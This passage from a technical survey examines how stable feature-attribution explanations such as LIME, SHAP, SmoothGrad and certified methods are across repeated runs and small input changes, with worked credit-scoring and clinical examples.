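which is Jaccard distance applied to the areas under two curves. It is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number such that every pair among the top $k$ features is at least some threshold apart. Conti and colleagues use 0.9.

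For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the distance is

$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Means two standard deviations apart give $z = 1$, $\Phi(z) = 0.841$ and a distance of about 0.81. That falls short of the threshold, even though the lower feature would come out ahead in only 8% of runs if the errors were independent. Reaching 0.9 takes a gap of 2.67 standard deviations, at which the order reverses in about 3% of runs. In the savings example, the distance is 0.55 with 1,000 samples, 0.81 with 4,000 and 0.98 with 16,000, so only the largest sample would count as separating the two features.

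The test compares pairs of features, so a single feature cannot fail it and $k$ is always at least 1. An explanation with $k = 1$ may therefore not identify the leading feature reliably.

Conti and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and DiCE on four datasets, running each method 50 times on each of 50 predictions. DiCE uses random perturbations to look for counterfactuals, and they used it here to score features. A generator of random scores served as the baseline. Their results for a random forest imply the following shares of predictions on which one method had a strictly larger $k$ than another:

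| Dataset | SHAP above LIME | LIME above SHAP | LIME above DiCE | DiCE above random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 80% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 70% | 66% |
| Heart disease | 64% | 26% | 68% | 36% |
| Mobile phones | 84% | 4% | 82% | 18% |

SHAP also performed best on the other three model types tested. DiCE did little better than random scores on two of the datasets, which is a poor result for a method people might use to rank reasons.

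The experiment gives only limited evidence of SHAP's consistency. On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP's attributions were identical across runs to the precision the software reported. This would be very unlikely if the background data had changed between runs, so these results cover only subset sampling, and the diabetes data have few enough features for SHAP to evaluate every subset instead of sampling. LIME had to draw new artificial records for each run. The comparison is fair for someone who always uses the same background file, but it doesn't measure how much SHAP's attributions depend on which records are in that file.

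Fewer than 50 runs usually gave similar distances, although five runs overestimated them on the mobile phone data. Conti and colleagues also found that a group of features can be stable even when the order within it isn't. On the churn data, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60% of explanations, but the top four were in only about 30%. A bank that reports a group of reasons could use this separation to choose how many to list, instead of always listing three. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a method that returned the same wrong ranking every time would get the highest possible $k$.

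### How often SHAP's main reasons change

Hwang and colleagues did vary the background data. They used one seed for training the model and another for the explanation method, so they could vary each separately. (Retraining usually caused more disagreement on their two small datasets, and the explanation method caused more on the two large ones.) With the model fixed, they explained each prediction five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background records, a common size in SHAP's official tutorials. They compared all ten pairs of runs.

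Euclidean distance exceeded its reference level in roughly 0% of comparisons for every dataset and model in the main results. The rankings were much less stable. The next table shows the results for Kernel SHAP with randomly chosen background records, applied to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

| Dataset | People | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature | People whose leading feature changed within five runs |
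|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 9,192 | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the first two datasets, most of the disagreement is about which feature comes third. But on Give Me Some Credit, which is about serious payment delinquency, two runs named different leading features for the same person 42.9% of the time, and for two-thirds of the people, five runs did not all agree on the leading feature. The main reason given in a refusal letter would often depend on which 100 past borrowers the software happened to pick.

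Rankings also changed for the other types of model. Across all five types and the three ways of sampling the background, the top three features on Give Me Some Credit differed in 10% to 65% of comparisons. Permutation SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders, also produced small Euclidean distances and changing ranks.

Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) and uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions, but for several models on Give Me Some Credit they were less stable for confident ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions in those cases are small and close together, so minor fluctuations reorder them. This fits the data, though they did not measure the gaps between attributions within individual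 explanations.

Alice is a real but extreme record in German Credit. The model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad risk, and no two of the five runs had the same top three features. The attribution for her existing credit lines ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. Hwang and colleagues include a feature in the stable core if it is in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Alice had no such features, while the median applicant in the dataset had three.

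Runs seem to disagree more when there are more features. On the heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, the top feature differed in 34% to 38% of comparisons and the top three in 78% to 84%. The ten features that Kernel SHAP keeps on this dataset often differed between runs, as happens with LIME's Lasso step.

### More samples

Hwang and colleagues repeated the Give Me Some Credit experiment with 1,600 background records instead of 100. The share of comparisons with different top threes fell from 49% to 19%, though not with every increase in between. Sixteen times as many records should cut the noise in the attributions to about a quarter, so the rankings improved more slowly than the attributions, presumably because many features are nearly tied.

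Kernel SHAP can run without sampling noise on the diabetes data. It evaluates all 256 subsets of the eight features and uses all 313 training records as the background. With this setup, disagreement between runs fell to about zero. Each explanation takes around 80,000 model evaluations, fewer than the 102,400 needed for Give Me Some Credit with only 100 background records. Some users are therefore accepting explanations that vary between runs when they could compute exact ones.

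On German Credit, using all 790 training records as the background removed only one source of noise. The top three features still differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the two neural networks, because Kernel SHAP evaluated only 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets.

Covert and Lee proposed evaluating each sampled subset together with its complement, the features it leaves out, and found that this reduced the variance for the same number of evaluations. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired sampling is exact if no more than two features interact at a time. Permutation SHAP, which pairs each order of the features with its reverse, shows why. When two features interact, their joint effect goes to whichever comes later. Reversing the order gives it to the other feature, so the average splits it equally, as the Shapley value does. Under that condition, one order and its reverse are enough. Pairing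 does not reduce noise from the background data.

Anyone who has already run SHAP several times can average the results. Shapley values are linear in the model outputs, so if each run evaluates every subset of features, averaging five explanations that each use 100 background records gives exactly the explanation that uses all 500. Computing time is the main obstacle to repeated runs. One run over the 9,000 people in the Give Me Some Credit dataset took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, or almost ten seconds per person.

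### Stopping rules and credible intervals

Since close features need more samples, a method could keep sampling until it can tell them apart. Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME does this each time the Lasso is about to add a feature. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the correlations of the two best candidates with the unexplained part of the output, and $\hat s^2$ the estimated variance of the difference for a single artificial record. S-LIME accepts the leading candidate if

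$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat s^2}{n}},$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The 2 is there because the rule is about whether a repeated run would make the same choice, and a repeated run has noise of its own. If the test fails with a p-value of $p$, S-LIME increases the sample to

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

and starts again. With 1,000 records and a p-value of 0.2, it would ask for about 3,800.

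S-LIME ranked the same feature first in all 20 runs on the breast cancer example, compared with 61% agreement for LIME. A harder test used a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features (24 hourly readings of 25 measurements). For two patients, pairs of LIME runs agreed on the leading feature 37% and 31% of the time, while S-LIME runs always agreed. The comparison is uneven because LIME had 1,000 records and S-LIME could use up to 100,000. S-LIME's real advantage is that it draws extra samples only when two features are nearly tied.

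If two features are exactly tied, no sample is large enough to separate them. S-LIME therefore limits the sample size. When it reaches the limit, it makes one last pass without testing and returns the features that rank highest. Reporting the tie would be more informative.

Credible intervals make such ties visible. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) replaces the regression inside LIME and Kernel SHAP with a Bayesian one. The resulting methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, return a range of plausible values for each attribution. In an example from COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants were arrested again, the intervals from 100 samples overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 samples, the defendant's sex was clearly the most important feature.

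Each interval is centred on the number that LIME or Kernel SHAP would have returned from the same samples, so the intervals describe the noise without reducing it. To check them, Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 samples and counted how often they contained the estimate from 10,000 samples. The intervals contained it 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP, depending on the dataset, which is good calibration for sampling error. But an interval from one run can't show how far the answer would move with different background data, or whether a linear approximation suits the model.

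The intervals also help in planning. After $S$ initial samples, the estimated number still needed is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,\bigl(W/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\bigr)^2} - S,$$

where $s^2$ measures how badly the linear model fits, $\bar\pi$ is the average kernel weight, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and $W$ is the desired distance from the centre of the interval to its end. If 200 samples give a $W$ of 0.2, halving it takes 600 more. On images of handwritten fours, the number needed for high precision ranged from 200 to 20,000, so any fixed sample size would be wasteful for some images and inadequate for others. Slack and colleagues also describe a way to choose the most informative samples, which speeds up the process by up to a factor of two. Their headline result, a 53% gain in stability, is about slightly altered inputs and not repeated runs.

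Where noise remains, a user can at least report it. Hwang and colleagues recommend giving each feature's median attribution, the range of its ranks and how often it made the top three.

### Deterministic variants and wider kernels

Some methods avoid sampling. DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019, replaces LIME's artificial records with real ones. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster that best matches the input, and fits the linear model to the records in that cluster. Every run gives the same explanation. But Visani and colleagues warn that the fit may be poor where there are few training records. An unusual applicant, who may most need an explanation, is likely to be in such a region. Zhou and colleagues add that the user needs access to the training data.

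Exact formulas exist for some models. SHAP for logistic regression always gives the same explanation for a particular model if the background is fixed, as *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute Shapley values without sampling subsets. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that its results usually differ from Kernel SHAP's, mainly because the two treat absent features differently. TreeSHAP accounts for how the absent features depend on the known ones, while Kernel SHAP typically ignores this. Switching from Kernel SHAP to TreeSHAP therefore removes noise but also changes the quantity being computed.

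A wider kernel makes LIME more stable because more of the artificial records count. It also makes the explanation less local, since the linear model has to describe a larger region. *OptiLIME* (2020) treats this as a trade-off and looks for the most stable width at which the linear model still fits adequately near the input, as measured by $R^2$, the share of variation that the model explains. This is a sensible way to choose the width, but as Zhou and colleagues observe, it doesn't reduce the noise at any given width.

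### Choosing the background data

Hwang and colleagues tested whether better-chosen background records would stabilise SHAP. One method, CTE, selects 100 records whose distribution closely matches that of the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, where disagreement was worst, CTE reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% of comparisons to 32.0%. On German Credit and the diabetes data, disagreement was slightly higher with CTE than with random records.

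K-Means, another common choice, greatly reduced the differences between runs. It divides the training data into 100 clusters and uses each cluster's centre as a background record, weighted by cluster size. However, the results were often far from those obtained with the full training data as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from the full-data version in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random records and 16% for CTE.

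The reason is that a model's average output for several records generally differs from its output for the average record. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 80% for incomes below 20,000 euros and at 10% for higher ones. Four past applicants earned 10,000, 15,000, 30,000 and 45,000 euros, so their average predicted risk is 45%. K-Means might replace them with one applicant earning their mean income of 25,000, which the software would round to the nearest observed value, 30,000. That applicant's predicted risk is 10%. For someone earning 12,000 euros, whose predicted risk is 80%, income then contributes 70 percentage points instead of 35.

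Random sampling makes errors in both directions that cancel out over many runs. The K-Means error is nearly the same every time, so repeating the run doesn't reveal it. A linear model would avoid the problem, apart from rounding, because its output for an average record is the average of its outputs for the individual records. But decision trees contain many thresholds like the one in the example.

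Hwang and colleagues point out that this is not strictly an error, since K-Means explanations estimate Shapley values for a different, compressed population. A bank could defend that choice if it disclosed it, but it could not present the result as a comparison with its actual past applicants. If the aim is to give the same explanation every time, the bank would do better to choose a comparison population, such as everyone who applied in the previous year, and use all of those records or as many as it can process. Reusing one saved random sample of 100 would be just as repeatable, but the main reason given for a refusal could still depend on which applicants were in the sample.

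## Small changes to the input

Even if the bank removes all run-to-run noise from SHAP, Alice might get different reasons if her savings were ten euros higher. The cause could be the explanation method or the model.

### Early fragility results

The concern began with image networks. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested a network that classifies images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer to compensate. All predictions and gradients stayed the same, but some attributions changed.

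One of these was gradient × input, which multiplies each input value by its slope. Suppose a model computes $2x$ and the input is 0.8, so the output and the attribution are both 1.6. After the shift, the input is −0.2 and the model computes $2x + 2$. The output is still 1.6, but the attribution is −0.4. Integrated gradients also changed if the baseline was zero, because zero meant black before the shift and white after it. With a black image as the baseline, the attributions stayed the same. This instability is clearly a fault of the explanation, since the model treated every digit as before and only the encoding changed.

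Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, made each pixel of 512 photographs randomly lighter or darker by 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The predicted classes didn't change, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels rated most important stayed in the top 1,000. This held for simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a standard 224-by-224 image would share about 2%, so the new importance maps were still related to the old ones. The noise also left the maps' overall shape largely intact. A doctor who only wants to know which part of a scan mattered might not notice the difference, but it would affect software that uses individual pixels.

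People can also manipulate explanations while leaving the prediction almost unchanged, as Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019).

### Three families of measures

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the first widely used measure of input stability. If $e(x)$ is the list of attributions for input $x$, their local Lipschitz estimate is

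$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The estimate is the largest ratio found near $x$ between the change in the explanation and the change in the input. A value of 5 means that for some nearby input, the explanation changed five times as much as the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say no single value is ideal, and they use the estimate only to compare methods.

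Max-sensitivity leaves out the division. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$\max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|e(x)-e(x')\|.$$

It is at most $r$ times the local Lipschitz estimate for the same radius. Its advantage is that it stays finite as long as the attributions do, whereas the local Lipschitz estimate can grow without limit if the explanation jumps. Both give a perfect score of zero to an explanation that never changes.

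Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that such measures treat similar inputs as if the model must handle them similarly. They propose measuring the change in the explanation against a change in the model:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\bigl\| \frac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)} \bigr\|}{\max\bigl(D(x,x'),\ \epsilon_{\min}\bigr)}.$$

The division by $e(x)$ is feature by feature, so the numerator combines percentage changes. This makes methods with very different scales easier to compare. There are three choices of $D$:

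- For relative input stability, $D$ is the size of the percentage changes in the input.
- For relative representation stability, it is the size of the percentage changes in the numbers that one of the network's internal layers computes.
- For relative output stability, it is the plain change in the model's raw scores, before the model converts them to probabilities.

The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite their names, all three scores are higher for less stable explanations.

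### Which inputs count as close, and how to search them

Each of these measures depends on which nearby inputs are compared with the original. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola usually searched all inputs within 0.1 of the original. That made little sense for COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset whose features are categories, so they compared each defendant only with similar defendants in the test data. These comparisons use realistic inputs, but the result depends on who happens to be in the dataset. Agarwal and colleagues instead made 50 noisy copies of each record, adding small random amounts to numerical features and occasionally changing yes-or-no ones.

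Agarwal and colleagues also discarded copies for which the model predicted a different class. Max-sensitivity includes such copies, so a high value may mean only that the input was close to a decision boundary, where the explanation should change.

All these measures estimate the worst case, but none of the studies could check every neighbour. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limited their search to 200 evaluations per input for most methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Yeh and colleagues sampled neighbours at random. The reported maximum is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum, and a slow method may look more stable than it is because the search was shorter.

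Sampling noise can also make LIME and SHAP look less stable than they are. Suppose the noise in one attribution has a standard deviation of 0.02, as in the earlier savings example. Two independent runs then typically differ by about 0.028. If the inputs are 0.01 apart, the ratio of attribution change to input change is 2.8, even if changing the input had no effect. A fair test should use the same random draws for both inputs or compare the difference with the method's own noise.

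An average over nearby inputs is the better guide to ordinary measurement error, such as a slightly inaccurate blood pressure reading. The worst case matters more if someone has a reason to choose the input carefully. The two measures can differ widely, as a very small model shows.

### A model that takes the larger of two numbers

Suppose a bank scores an applicant's risk as the larger of two indicators, one for debts and one for missed payments:

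$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

One applicant has inputs (1.00, 0.99) and another has (0.99, 1.00). Both have a risk of 1.00, and their inputs are about 0.014 apart. The first applicant's gradient is (1, 0), since only a change in debts would have an immediate effect on the risk. The second applicant's gradient is (0, 1). The gradients are about 1.41 apart, which is 100 times the distance between the inputs.

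The first applicant's local Lipschitz estimate is even higher, at 200, because the gradient already flips where the indicators are equal, 0.0071 away. For a gap of $g$ between the indicators, the estimate is $2/g$, which grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Max-sensitivity is 1.41 if the radius is greater than 0.0071 and zero if it is smaller, so the result here depends entirely on the choice of radius.

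Shapley values behave differently. With a baseline of zero, the first applicant's debts alone would give a risk of 1.00, missed payments alone 0.99, and both together 1.00. Debts add 1.00 if they are counted first and 0.01 if they are counted second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.505, which leaves 0.495 for missed payments. For the second applicant, the values are 0.495 for debts and 0.505 for missed payments. The values changed by the same amount as the input, a ratio of 1, and for positive inputs to this model the ratio never exceeds 1.15. But missed payments now have the larger value, so a letter that gives only the main reason would give a different one.

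The worst and average cases diverge slightly further from the tie. For an applicant at (1.00, 0.94), the gradient can still flip within a radius of 0.05, so max-sensitivity is 1.41. But missed payments are the larger indicator for only 3.5% of the inputs within that radius, and the average change is about 0.05. A sample of fifty random neighbours would contain no flip 17% of the time.

### Whether the explanation or the model is at fault

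Ghorbani and colleagues argued that the gradient maps in their experiments were correct and that the network was fragile. The same defence applies here. A small increase in missed payments would affect the second applicant's risk but not the first's. An explanation that left out this difference would misdescribe the model's slope, even though the output itself is steady.

The gradient is still a poor guide for the first applicant. It suggests that they should reduce debts and can ignore missed payments, but even eliminating the debts would lower the risk only from 1.00 to 0.99. Shapley values correctly show that either indicator alone is almost enough to produce the score. Asking why the risk is high combines two questions, and only one of the answers changes abruptly when the input changes slightly. The gradient is calculated correctly, unlike the attributions in the experiment by Kindermans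 and colleagues, but using it for advice about large changes would be a mistake.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola similarly argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including unstable ones, while someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data may need an explanation that is even more stable than the model. Such an explanation seems reasonable if readers know that it describes a neighbourhood of inputs. It is harder to justify when a bank explains one refusal, because the applicant wants to know what happened in that case.

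The relative measures were meant to account for changes in the model's behaviour. The table gives their values for the two applicants, calculated from this pair alone instead of as the maximum over a neighbourhood.

| Measure | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between explanations | 1.41 | 0.014 |
| Ratio to distance between inputs | 100 | 1.0 |
| Relative input stability | undefined | 2.0 |
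| Relative output stability, $\epsilon_{\min} = 0.001$ | undefined | 28 |
| Relative output stability, $\epsilon_{\min} = 0.0001$ | undefined | 283 |
| Relative representation stability, layer that compares the indicators | undefined | 0.014 |
| Relative representation stability, layer that copies them | undefined | 2.0 |

The gradient has no relative scores because one of its entries is zero, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. For the Shapley values, relative output stability depends entirely on $\epsilon_{\min}$ because the output didn't change. It also assumes that the same output means the same behaviour, which is wrong for this model.

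Relative representation stability comes closer to the right idea, because a network's internal layers can show that it has switched from one indicator to the other. But the score depends on the choice of layer. A network can compute the maximum by adding $x_2$ to the positive part of $x_1 - x_2$. If its first layer calculates that difference, the layer's output changes by 200% between the two applicants, and the explanation is scored as extremely stable. A second network might copy both indicators in its first layer and compare them in the next. It computes the same function and has the same Shapley values, but its score for the first layer is about 140 times as high. Agarwal and colleagues are right that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, but their measures don't reliably detect changes in behaviour.

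### Measurements on tabular and clinical data

Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset for predicting incomes. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output measures, by an average of 12.7%. Scores were always lower for relative input stability than for the other two measures, but this comparison means little because each measure divides by a different kind of quantity.

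Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a neural network. On handwritten digits, all the methods they tried were sensitive to small changes. LIME was the most sensitive, even though the search for its worst case was shorter. For a photograph of a dog, the worst change they found lowered the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the gradient map look very different.

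More recent work has turned to patients. In 2024, Schäfer, Vanek and Wiese, in *Quantifying Explanation Stability and Robustness*, developed an average-case score using a model that predicts deaths among stroke patients in intensive care. They make $k$ slightly altered copies of each of $s$ records, all with the same prediction as the original, and calculate

$$1 - \frac{1}{sk}\sum_{x}\sum_{x'} \frac{d\bigl(e(x), e(x')\bigr)}{d_{\max}},$$

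where $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between the explanations of any two patients in the dataset. A score of 1 means that the small changes had no effect.

The score is easy to read, but it depends heavily on the two most dissimilar patients. If small changes move explanations by 0.1 on average and $d_{\max}$ is 2, the score is 0.95. Adding one very unusual patient could raise $d_{\max}$ to 4 and the score to 0.975, even though the other patients' explanations are no more stable. A hospital would do better to also report the average distance or how often the leading feature changed.

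Stability also depends on the type of change. Conti and colleagues describe experiments in which Pawlicki disturbed the inputs to SHAP by shuffling values, inserting medians and adding random noise. Shuffling had the largest effect, and stability differed between datasets. But shuffling could, for example, replace one patient's blood pressure with another's, which is not a small change, so a different explanation may be correct.

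### Self-explaining networks

If a model's slopes change abruptly, one remedy is to train a different model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed networks of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

The $h_i$ are concepts, which may be either the original features or patterns that the network learns, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit. The $\theta_i$ are coefficients that work like the weights in a linear model, except that they can vary with the input. The concepts and coefficients together are the explanation, and the network uses them directly to make its prediction.

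To keep the coefficients from changing too quickly, training adds a penalty on

$$\bigl\| \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x) \bigr\|,$$

where $J_h$ contains the rates at which the concepts change with the input. If the concepts are just the input features, this is the difference between the coefficients and the true slopes. Suppose there is one feature and the coefficient equals the feature itself, so that $f(x) = x \cdot x$. At $x = 3$ the coefficient is 3, but the true slope is 6, because the coefficient also rises with $x$. The penalty is 3. A constant coefficient would have no penalty.

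On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one tested. The self-explaining networks also had much lower Lipschitz estimates than LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods, even though the search for bad cases was more effective on these networks because it could follow their gradients. However, LIME and SHAP used only 100 samples per explanation, so some of their apparent instability may have been sampling noise.

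The penalty doesn't rule out jumps like the one in the two-indicator example. The coefficients (1, 0) on one side of the tie and (0, 1) on the other match the model's slopes exactly, so the penalty is zero everywhere except at the tie. A neural network would have to switch between them gradually over a narrow band, but the penalty would have little effect if few training records fell within that band.

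The penalty also applies only to the coefficients. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) showed that the concepts themselves can change drastically when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. One of the tested networks uses the same coefficients for every input, so it has a perfect Lipschitz estimate of zero, even though a reader would see quite different explanations.

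### Smoother activations

Other remedies leave the prediction alone and smooth only the explanation. Many networks contain ReLU units, which return the positive part of a number and zero otherwise. Their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each unit with a rounded version, called softplus, when calculating the explanation:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr).$$

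A lower $\beta$ makes the corner rounder. They proved that between two inputs with the same output, the gradient's direction changes by at most $\beta C$ times the distance between them. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and the distance is the length of the shortest path along which the output stays constant. This path can be much longer than the straight line between the inputs, so inputs that look almost identical can still have very different explanations.

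With $\beta = 1$, the gradient is (0.5025, 0.4975) for the bank's first applicant and (0.4975, 0.5025) for the second. The order still flips, but the ratio of the change in the gradient to the change in the input falls from 100 to 0.5. However, this gradient belongs to the rounded model, which is a different function and would put the first applicant's risk at 1.69 instead of 1.00. For someone at (1.00, 0.50), 38% of the rounded model's slope would come from missed payments, although they don't affect the real model's output until they double. Dombrowski and colleagues found that $\beta$ near 1 worked well for their image networks, but the right value depends on the scale of the numbers inside the network.

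### Averaging over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad calculates the gradient at many noisy copies of the input and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a network with a single layer, SmoothGrad is nearly equivalent to using softplus. Softplus needs only one calculation, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

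*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a Lipschitz bound for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a variant of LIME. The bound is proportional to the model's largest gradient and inversely proportional to $\sigma$, and it doesn't depend on the number of features. In the example of the two applicants, setting $\sigma = 0.05$ gives the first applicant an averaged gradient of (0.556, 0.444) and reduces the ratio from 100 to about 11. Setting $\sigma = 0.5$ reduces it to 1.1.

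These figures assume infinitely many copies. With 50 copies and $\sigma = 0.05$, each entry of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 0.07. Two runs for the same applicant would typically differ by about 0.10, almost as much as the true difference of 0.11 between the two applicants. SmoothGrad can therefore make an explanation more stable when the input changes but less consistent from run to run. Kindermans and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad is sensitive to the encoding if the method it averages is.

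Yeh and colleagues proved that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original over the surrounding inputs. Smoothing can still raise max-sensitivity at some points. For an applicant at (1.00, 0.80), the plain gradient is constant within a radius of 0.05, so its max-sensitivity is zero. Averaging with $\sigma = 0.1$ includes more distant inputs, some of them past the switch between indicators, and raises max-sensitivity to 0.14.

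Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing can make explanations both more stable and more faithful, despite the usual worry that it makes them less faithful. They measured faithfulness with infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation implies and the actual change when the input is altered. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The paper's text describes improvements on every dataset, but for gradient × input on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

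Smoothing has a drawback even though it improves both scores. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the real tension is between being faithful to the model at one point and being faithful on average over a neighbourhood. The averaged gradient (0.556, 0.444) is a better summary of the model's behaviour around the first applicant, but a less accurate description of the slope at that exact point.

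Training the model to withstand deliberately altered inputs might also help, but the evidence conflicts. Yeh and colleagues report that such training lowered both max-sensitivity and infidelity for gradients. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) observed in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* that its standard form did not make explanations robust.

### What the certificates guarantee

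All the measurements described so far check only some neighbouring inputs. A certificate is a proof that covers every input within a stated distance. Levine and colleagues developed one for the most important pixels in an image. Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, takes many noisy copies of the image and marks the pixels with the largest gradients in each. It then scores each pixel by the share of copies in which it was marked.

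Let $s_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest score, $\sigma$ the amount of noise, and $\rho$ the largest change to the image that the certificate should cover. If

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge s_{[2K-i]},$$

then at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels remain in the top $K$ after any such change. Suppose $K$ is 100, the 60th score is 0.9 and the 140th is 0.6. At least 60 of the top 100 pixels are then certain to remain for any $\rho$ up to $0.51\sigma$. The comparison is with the 140th pixel because only 39 pixels rank between the top 100 and that one. Even if all 39 moved up, 61 of the original pixels would remain. A pixel from further down can enter only if the first 60 are all still above it.

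The guarantee covers membership of the top $K$, but not the order or sizes of the scores, and it applies only to the smoothed map. Because the software estimates the scores from a finite number of copies, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and compares the map the software computed with the exact average for the altered image. With 50 copies, the estimation error for a standard photograph is so large that the two scores would have to be at least 0.79 apart. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, but ordinary SmoothGrad still gave no useful guarantee, so they developed the version that marks pixels.

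The certified changes are also tiny. In the main tests, $\rho$ was 0.03 for the whole image, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The random noise that Ghorbani and colleagues added was about 400 times as large by the same measure, so the certificate can't show that a map would survive it.

Levine and colleagues also describe an earlier certificate, by Lee and colleagues, that gives a distance within which the gradient map stays exactly the same. It works for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. For the bank's first applicant, that distance would be 0.0071. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats the heatmap as a set of labels, one per pixel, and certifies each pixel individually instead of only the total overlap.

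Some "stability" certificates guarantee that the model's prediction, rather than the explanation, stays the same. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, study explanations that list the important features. They call such an explanation stable if the model makes the same prediction from those features alone as it does when any others are also visible. In one of their examples, a network recognised a goldfish from the most important quarter of a photograph but predicted an axolotl when one more patch became visible, so the explanation was not stable.

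Checking every combination of extra features is impossible for a large input, so Xue and colleagues certify two limited versions. Incremental stability with radius $r$ means that revealing up to $r$ more features doesn't change the prediction. Decremental stability means that one can start with the full input and remove up to $r$ features that aren't in the explanation. Both require a smoothed model, which averages the original model's outputs over many copies of the input and keeps each feature in a copy with probability $\lambda$. The radius is then

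$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the smoothed model's probabilities for its two most likely classes. For the incremental radius, these are the probabilities when only the explanation's features are visible, and for the decremental radius, those for the full input. If the gap between them is 0.5, the certificate covers one feature when $\lambda$ is 1/4 and two when it is 1/8. Even with a gap of 1, a $\lambda$ of 1/8 can't certify more than four features. Lowering $\lambda$ further extends the guarantee, but the model then has to make its prediction from very little of the input.

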